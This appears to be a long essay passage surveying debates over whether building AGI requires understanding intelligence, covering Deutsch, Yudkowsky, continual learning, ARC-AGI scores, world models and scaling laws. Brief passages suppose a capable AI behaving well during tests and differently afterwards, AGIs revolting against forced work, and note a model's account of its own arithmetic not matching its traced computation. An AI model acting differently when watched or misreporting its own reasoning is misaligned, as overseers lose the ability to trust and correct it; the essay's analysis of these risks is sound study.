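They had also disagreed about what a learning machine would need at the start. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, because a machine would have to inherit big chunks of what people already know. Yudkowsky expected it to learn much more for itself, but he thought its makers would have to build in causal graphs, basic logic and Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence), at least as procedures. Both were partly wrong. The makers of language models built in no causal graphs or rules of logic,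 and the models learned from largely unprocessed text. That text is also the biggest store of human knowledge, so Hanson was right that a machine would have to inherit a great deal, but he overestimated how hard it would be to pass on.

### Deutsch's argument about explanations

In his essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch wrote that research on AGI had made no progress in six decades, and blamed bad philosophy. People can create new explanations, such as the idea that apples fall because spacetime is curved, but he thinks no ape or existing program can. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people develop theories by making guesses, criticising them and throwing out the bad ones, rather than by extracting theories from observations. Nobody understands the guessing well enough to program it, so Deutsch expects no AGI until philosophers make progress. He thinks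 a single idea might be enough, but it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

Part of his argument is mathematical. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, objects that Bayes' rule can only adjust or choose among ideas that somebody already has. The rule is

P(theory | evidence) = P(evidence | theory) × P(theory) / P(evidence)

If a theory starts with probability zero because nobody has thought of it, no evidence can raise its probability. In *Creative blocks*, an online thread about the 2012 essay, readers brought up Solomonoff induction, which gives every possible computer program some probability at the start. This includes every computable theory, so it answers the objection in principle. But no computer can carry out the full scheme, so a real machine still needs a way to reach good theories without trying them all. Deutsch would call this creativity. At least one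 reader thought it was an engineering problem of finding better methods of search and learning.

The other part is about goals. Deutsch says that chess programs have improved since 1948 by narrowing their search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. Nobody can specify a new explanation in advance, so he sees no test to train a program against. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch imagines a machine built in 1900 to find better ways of generating electricity. If its designers had limited it to ideas that seemed relevant then, it would never have considered the uranium atom. He concludes that anyone who wants AGI must stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

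This doesn't follow, because a fixed objective limits what earns a reward, and a system may use any idea to earn it. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, yet it produced people who invent theories and sometimes choose to have no children. Deutsch accepts that human thought evolved, and he objects to repeating the process in a simulation mainly because it would cause vast suffering. So he grants that a process with no philosophy can create a thinker. Similarly, training a network to predict text strengthens whatever improves its predictions, which could include a grasp of the physics a passage describes.

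### The remedies that worked

Several of the remedies that Yudkowsky mocked describe how engineers made language models. They trained neural networks on text from the Web, let them learn from examples how words are related, and used ever larger computers, without knowing how the resulting models worked. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), an essay by an admirer of the parable, admits that it "aged not so well". Some of the other remedies have done much less. Hand-entered facts never gave a machine common sense, and nobody has run a scanned human brain.

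The 2023 essay traces the mistake to the comparison with arithmetic. Language and induction (drawing general rules from examples) are both more complicated than addition, so it would be a huge detour for a machine to learn them just to add. But both are part of intelligence, so learning them is a sensible route to the rest of it. According to the essay, Yudkowsky had assumed that intelligence has a simple core, something like the mathematics of probability, from which language would follow. The essay treats language models as evidence against that assumption, but not as proof.

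A simpler problem with the parable is that neural networks can learn addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network they had trained to add numbers on a kind of clock face with 113 hours, where totals wrap round to zero. They trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised them, but after much more training it could also do the sums it had not seen. When the researchers analysed the trained network, they found that it treated each number as a rotation and combined the rotations using sines and cosines. Nobody had programmed that method, and the researchers discovered it only after the network had learned to add.

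Neural networks show that a machine can regenerate knowledge that its makers cannot, which Yudkowsky's parable assumes is impossible. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 400 problems, and that its AI has apparently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. A recording of human answers could not have contained these results, yet no engineer at OpenAI could have hand-written the parameters that produced them.

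One early reader of the parable pointed out that random shots are more likely to hit a target than no shots, but still thought that building AGI without much better understanding would be like winning the lottery. Another warned that a systematic search might take exponentially many shots. They were right about blind search. Setting 100 two-way switches correctly by guesswork could take up to 2^100 tries, or about 10^30. But if each flip shows whether the result has improved, and the switches do not affect one another, 100 flips are enough. Training a network is harder than that because its parameters do affect one another, but calculating the slope of the error shows which way to adjust every parameter at once. Engineers, unlike Yudkowsky's blindfolded archer, can therefore use each miss to correct the next shot.

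In Yudkowsky's defence, these engineers did understand how to measure error and reduce it, and they found by experiment which network designs learn well. But he had asked for much more. In 2008 he challenged advocates of neural networks to go through the mental operations that lead to intelligence, step by step, without pointing to humans as an example. The makers of language models could not do that, but they still built machines that write, program and prove theorems.

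### Whether language models are the thing meant

Defenders of the original view can reply that language models are not AGI, so their success does not refute that view. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin say that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Pearl, whose work Yudkowsky had held up as a model, thinks that deep learning has produced "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, *QOTD*, 2026). A follower of Deutsch argues in *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* that language models remix their training data and never create new explanations, so AGI still requires a breakthrough in philosophy.

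Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in January 2026. In remarks that Marcus (2026) transcribes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that current systems were "nowhere near" inventing a theory as Einstein did. Even so, by October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

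The defence is worth little unless its supporters say what would change their minds, and Deutsch has done so. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of fitting gravity into quantum theory, and could explain its reasoning. Deutsch agreed that this would be AGI, as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports. No system has passed this test. But Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have candidate theories but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. A machine could therefore propose the right theory decades before anyone could confirm it.

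As a better test, Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The evidence for that theory already exists, so examiners could judge the answer at once. But they would have to check very carefully that no later physics had slipped into the training data.

The charge that models only remix does not fit the recent mathematics well. Settling the Jacobian conjecture, for example, took something that mathematicians' papers did not contain. Deutsch could answer that people had posed the question and mathematicians can check a proof, whereas a new theory of physics often begins when someone notices a problem nobody has stated. Current systems may well lack that ability, but that does not mean their makers must understand it before they can produce it. Engineers have produced many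 other abilities through training without fully understanding them, and Deutsch's argument about fixed objectives does not show why this one should be different.

### Understanding needed to build and understanding needed to control

Yudkowsky has since changed the claim. In 2025 he published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. Its online supplement *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* says that attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends, and that the field advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs instead. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that people can understand intelligence in principle. They compare it to life, which scientists once believed chemistry and physics could never explain, a view Lord Kelvin still held in 1903. They also argue that evolution must have found some general pattern that works for many tasks,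 because humans with much the same brains went from chipping handaxes to designing nuclear reactors, while a bee's brain is specialised for hives and cannot build a dam.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that part of the science already exists. Mathematicians can define precisely what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and programmers understand the chess computer Deep Blue because they wrote its code by hand. These are good reasons to think that a theory of intelligence is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might not explain any particular language model. The same behaviour could arise in a thousand different places inside a model, so there may be no short description of how the model works. They compare it to a burning log, where chemistry explains what fire is but not which ember will fly off first.

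Proponents of this view now want such understanding mainly for the sake of alignment. Yudkowsky had raised that concern in 2008, so they did not invent it to save face after language models succeeded. An early reader of *Artificial Addition* had also compared AGI to the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be disastrous. But the claim that people must understand AGI to control it replaces the older claim that they must understand it to build it, without supporting that claim, and the practical consequences are nearly opposite. If nobody could build AGI without understanding it, ignorance would protect the world from premature attempts. If understanding is needed only for control, people can build an AGI they are unable to steer, and every improvement in training brings that closer.

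It is less clear that control requires a theory. Surgeons used ether from the 1840s without knowing how it removed consciousness, and people bred dogs for thousands of years without genetics. They learned by trial and error, which works when failures are visible, limited in scale and correctable. Developers can learn to control many AI systems the same way, through testing and monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case for needing a theory when a system is much more capable than its makers, because it might behave well during tests and differently afterwards, and a serious failure might leave nobody able to try again.

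Deutsch told Pinker that a system cannot be both creative and obedient. He said AGIs would be people, so forcing them to work would be slavery and could end in revolt. He would give them rights and bring them up as members of society. Pinker answered that a machine's goals are separate from its knowledge, so it could look for a new cure without wanting its freedom. If Deutsch is right, a complete theory of intelligence would let people understand what they had made, but it would not give them a safe way to command it.

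### What researchers can read inside a trained model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimate the rough size of the total. Others work out the last digit, using a learned fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The network combines the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had traced.

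They also found that when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas before it reached Austin. When it wrote rhyming verse, it often picked a possible rhyme before starting the line. These findings show that a language model can take intermediate steps and plan ahead, which an observer could not tell from its answers alone.

But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured just part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. They also worked with a simplified copy of the network, which may differ from the original in ways that matter. Researchers can therefore sometimes show how a model reached a particular answer, but they cannot yet list everything it might do in untested situations, which its makers would need to know to guarantee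 its behaviour.

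## The view that current systems lack essential abilities

Many researchers accept that AGI is possible and that engineers can build a great deal without a theory of intelligence, but they think current systems lack some mechanism that more data and computing power will not supply. Anyone who names a missing ability can usually also name a task that a system without it would fail.

### Mitchell's fallacies

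In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that able researchers keep making such forecasts because of four fallacies.

One fallacy is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus mocked as climbing a tree to reach the moon. Another is to assume that what people find easy must be easy for machines. People can walk down a crowded pavement without much thought only because human perception and movement evolved over a very long time. Researchers also mislead themselves with names. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it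 understood. Mitchell makes the same point about the names of tests, since a program can beat people at a "reading comprehension" benchmark by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Her fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, when research suggests that abstract thought builds on bodily experience. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) adds a fifth from one of Mitchell's talks, that intelligence can exist apart from an agent's particular motives and limits. Children, for instance, learn through curiosity and by watching where other people look.

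Some of these warnings have held up better than others. Mitchell's examples of the first fallacy included the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue did not lead to a more general system, but GPT-3 was an early model in the line that led to GPT-6 Astra. Some narrow successes are therefore first steps, and her argument gives no way to identify them in advance. Models without bodies have also learned to program and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fourth warning. The second warning has held up best. Models now solve mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, yet none that Epoch AI tested met its standard for an ordinary employee.

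Mitchell thought the missing ability was common sense. By this she meant an infant's basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other agents, as well as the ability to form abstractions and analogies. Later critics have named more specific gaps.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from experience without losing what was already learned. Voss and Jovanović (2023) argued in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that language models were extremely unlikely to become AGI with only minor enhancements, partly because they lacked this ability. They also wrote that such models fundamentally lack robust reasoning. The recent mathematics shows that models can now reason robustly, but they still lack continual learning.

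A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Within a session, it can use what a user tells it because the earlier text is part of its input. When the session ends, it loses that information unless software saves notes for the next one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made models' inability to learn on the job the best-known reason for expecting AGI later than the leading companies do. Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked, but he had no way to help a model improve like that. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who must then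 play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models could do many parts of a job but could not get better at it with experience. He thought solving this problem would have enormous effects, because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool everything they learned.

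The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes the same parameters that store old skills, so the old skills decay. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two workarounds. Developers can mix old material in with the new, or they can use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition. If W is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, the adapted version is

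W′ = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, but B and A together contain only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. This is cheap and leaves the old knowledge in place, but it suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

Companies also have a reason to keep models fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a safety institute tests a fixed model, so its findings hold until the next update. If the model learned from every user, it could become something the institute had never tested.

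Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the gap is one of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation and expected training runs of 10^27 FLOP soon, over 3,000 times as much. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once, but he expected companies to automate AI research before they reached that point.

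Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noting that AI companies were paying for special training in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn these skills on the job. The spending is some evidence that they aren't, but a company might reasonably pay for the training anyway, because the skills bring in money now and it is cheaper to teach a model Excel once than to have every copy work it out separately.

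A fair test would give a model and a new employee the same job and the same feedback for six months, then compare how much each had improved. In late 2026, models would still do badly. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that businesses have to guide reasoning models repeatedly, as though they were new employees. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which 80 per cent of executives said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had helped their organisation's earnings. Patel would expect this pattern, though slow reorganisation could also produce it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. In December 2025, he expected some company to release an early version of this ability within a year and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

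Written notes have proved more useful than the saxophone story suggests. A prize-winning paper in this year's ARC competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, described a system that keeps a complete record of what a model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. This works well for a game that lasts an hour or two. It is much less clear whether the record could hold what a video editor learns in six months, since much of that knowledge is never put into words.

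### Companies trying to make models keep learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no fixed model of it can stay accurate, so the agent has to keep updating. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

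His main evidence predates the company. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got 89 per cent right on early tasks but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values, and networks trained this way went on learning. The result holds for small networks, but it concerns losing the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting, and it does not show that the method will work in a model the size of Astra.

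Trajectory, a company about a year old with 18 employees, has a more modest plan. According to Inc. Russia, a customer takes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), connects it to the software its staff use, and collects data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Trajectory has paying customers, which shows that the service is useful, but a controlled comparison would better measure how much the models learn. The founders insist that humans control the retraining, which makes it safer but less like how an employee learns.

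Devotion AI Labs, founded in 2026, trains a second model on an organisation's habits and unwritten know-how, leaving the main model unchanged. The second model rewrites each request before the main one receives it. Mark Girolami, the company's chief scientist, told Tech.eu that the failure to learn continually has more to do with how companies design and deploy AI systems than with a basic limit of the architecture. If he is right, Patel described a real gap in the products, but closing it may not require a new kind of AI.

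### Learning from few examples

François Chollet judges a system by how well it acquires new skills, and especially by how few examples it needs. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that moves objects as if gravity pulled them. Suppose the grids are four rows high, and in the first pair a red square moves from the second row to the fourth. The rule could be "move down two rows" or "fall to the bottom". In the second pair, a blue square moves from the first row to the fourth, which rules out "move down two rows". In the third pair, a green square falls until it lands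 on a grey one. Most people can now work out the rule. A program that looks for statistical regularities has only three examples to learn from, and the next puzzle uses a different rule.

The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. This is close to the infant knowledge that Mitchell said nobody could give to machines. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for the first version.

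ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and has a handful of unexplained controls. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out, the score for each completed level was

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that took twice as many actions as that player got 25 per cent, so a low score can mean that a system took many actions or that it failed.

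| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition score | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
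| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with adapter |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. "Standard" means the shared connecting software, without the adapter that preserves a model's reasoning.

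Chollet was right that language models lacked a mechanism that scaling up training on text did not supply. From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models far larger, but the models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose only when developers added new methods. Some competitors used test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's parameters on the puzzle it is given, and OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. Engineers thus found the missing mechanism within about five years, while still building on the same kind of network.

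His foundation's later predictions were less accurate. In spring 2026, its paper on the new test still described highly efficient adaptation, the kind that produces "paradigm-shifting innovation", as well out of reach. The foundation also expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could finish a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this no longer held in September, when Astra took on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player of ten, but the margin is large. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

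The scores may overstate the models' general ability. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until it has practised millions of tasks like those in the test. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. ARC files store colours as numbers, and during one test Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt had not mentioned the code. Chollet (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, calls the general problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. Small specialised systems have also done well. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, for about four hours on one chip, and it solved around 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Nobody would call that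 network generally intelligent, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 cannot be enough to establish AGI.

The third version is harder to beat by practice, because its designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with hand-made supporting software, but zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's adapter contained no instructions for particular games. Its developers may still have trained it on thousands of invented games, in which case the dispute is about how to count that earlier experience. Astra needs little experience of each new game, but it may have needed a vast amount beforehand to learn so quickly. A defender of Astra could answer that people also start with a long evolutionary history.

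People still cost far less than AI systems. Running the full test with the adapter cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game before bonuses. It estimates that the energy used by the brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas. Current systems may lack this ability, but many people would struggle with such a test too. The earlier versions were persuasive because ordinary people found them easy.

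### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that predicting text is the wrong foundation. He wants machines to have a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts what happens next:

predicted next state = f(present state, action)

A machine with a good f can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and picking the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun says that a cat does something like this before it jumps onto a shelf, and that a language model does not.

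Part of his argument compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes), roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. The child gets this from one small part of the world, and most of it never appears in writing. But much of it is repetitive, and people blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, so the number of bytes cannot matter as much as the comparison suggests.

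Two of LeCun's more specific predictions have failed. In 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes that down. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He also argued that errors must accumulate. If each token has probability e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001 and n = 5,000, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice their mistakes and correct them. Models have also finished long programming tasks that METR uses, which they could not do if the argument were sound.

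Language models can also build simple world models. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code during the games, Astra wrote one program to predict enemy patrols' movements and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Another agent, Tycho, which can plan with a testable world model written as code, scored 100 per cent on the public games in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The game worlds are small and follow exact rules, so they lack most of what makes a kitchen difficult.

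LeCun's group developed a method for learning about the physical world from video. Predicting every pixel is wasteful because some details, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter, are unpredictable. The network therefore learns a compressed description of each scene that omits such details, and predicts the next description. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects correctly in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is impressive after so little robot data, but far from what a household robot would need.

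That month Meta also released IntPhys 2, a test that uses short films in which objects behave either normally or impossibly, such as by vanishing behind a screen. People spotted the impossible events almost every time, while most models did no better than guessing. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company devoted to world models. His broader claim has held up better than his examples. Language models have learned many facts about the physical world, but this does not show that they can act in it as well as a child can.

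### Generalising reliably

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image network and co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. To generalise is to do well in situations that differ from those in training. Sutskever likened models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

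If he is right, test scores overstate what a model can do elsewhere, and developers will have to train it separately for each new kind of work. One way to check is to change the surroundings of a task while keeping the skill the same, and measure how much performance drops. The ARC results come close to such a test. GPT-6.2 Astra played games with the same rules with and without the adapter, but its scores differed by about 30 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell nearly 48 points, from 97.5 to 49.8 per cent. The difference is partly due to memory, since the standard software makes a model choose which notes to keep. A person forced to rely on notes would also do worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

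The foundation's paper is more precise about when models fail. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether they are right. People can reason without either. The claim about knowledge is now weaker, because Astra has mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3, which avoid outside knowledge. The claim about feedback still fits the evidence. Models have improved fastest at games, programming and formal proofs, where success is clear. They remain much less dependable at work where success is a matter of judgement, such as designing a useful evaluation for METR. Zvi, an experienced user, wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways. That is only one person's impression, but a model that generalised as people do would be less likely to become more intelligent and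 less useful at the same time.

### What researchers said about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). A panel of 24 worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. It also reports that 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the weaknesses the panel saw in existing systems included long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and a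 grasp of physical reality.

The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers, not just a few well-known critics. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself. About 67 per cent of the respondents worked in universities and only 19 per cent in companies, so few had seen the strongest unreleased models. They also answered before ARC-AGI-3 existed and before models could finish tasks that take a person days. Given the question's wording, some respondents may not have counted long reasoning or test-time training as scaling, and both contributed to the progress that followed. Someone who answered "very unlikely" could therefore have been right that larger versions of the 2024 models would fall short, but badly wrong about how long it would take to find what was missing.

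## The view that search and scale can find it, perhaps by an unplanned route

Rich Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who now runs Oak Lab, has long argued that researchers do best when they give a computer a general method and let it search, rather than adding missing abilities by hand. Natural selection produced human minds without a designer, so at least one search of this kind has succeeded. If another can succeed on computers, the people who build AGI may not know how it works, and they may not even have been looking for it.

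### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred in one field after another over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improved it at once and gave them satisfaction. Later, progress levelled off, and the added knowledge made it harder to benefit from faster computers. Simpler methods that relied on search or learning, and used enormous amounts of computation, then overtook theirs. Sutton blames the timescale of research. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a typical project ends before the fall makes much difference, so researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed.

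IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess "were not good losers" and complained that brute force was not a general strategy or the way people play. Go took another 20 years. It has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering some 4 billion possibilities instead of 1.5 million. Go programs became strong only when they combined search with a learned estimate of who was winning, which they improved by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a successor that had never seen a human game beat that version 100–0.

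Speech recognition went the same way earlier. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more calculation, and neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges, cylinders and other features they thought important. Networks that learned their own features made that work obsolete.

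The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that human ingenuity had only moved somewhere else. Image networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position, so the network processes a cat in the corner of a picture the same way as a cat in the middle. People built that in because they already knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Deep Blue's makers also had grandmasters help them tune how it scored chess positions. So the historical cases show that less built-in knowledge beat more, but not that a machine can do without any. Sutton could accept this, since he wants people to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves.

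A bigger worry is that all four of Sutton's cases came with a quick way to score the result. A computer can tell who won a game, whether a transcript is right, and whether a picture labelled "cat" shows a cat. Nobody has a score for general intelligence that a computer can calculate billions of times. For the bitter lesson to apply to AGI, researchers need a substitute task that is easy to score but that a machine can't do very well without general ability. Predicting text is the best substitute anyone has found.

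### A formula for prediction error

Researchers use a number called the loss to measure how badly a language model predicts text. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over many tokens. A perfect predictor of perfectly predictable text would have a loss of 0.

A scaling law is a measured formula relating the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

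L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that would remain for an ideal predictor, because people do not write predictably. The other terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data.

To test their conclusions they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

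406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the correct token, roughly as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same training compute as Chinchilla, with four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on a large collection of exam questions.

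The result also corrected an expensive mistake. An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, at around 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out why the best ratio hardly changes with the budget. Compute is proportional to N × D, and if α and β are equal, the lowest loss for a fixed N × D comes when

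D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

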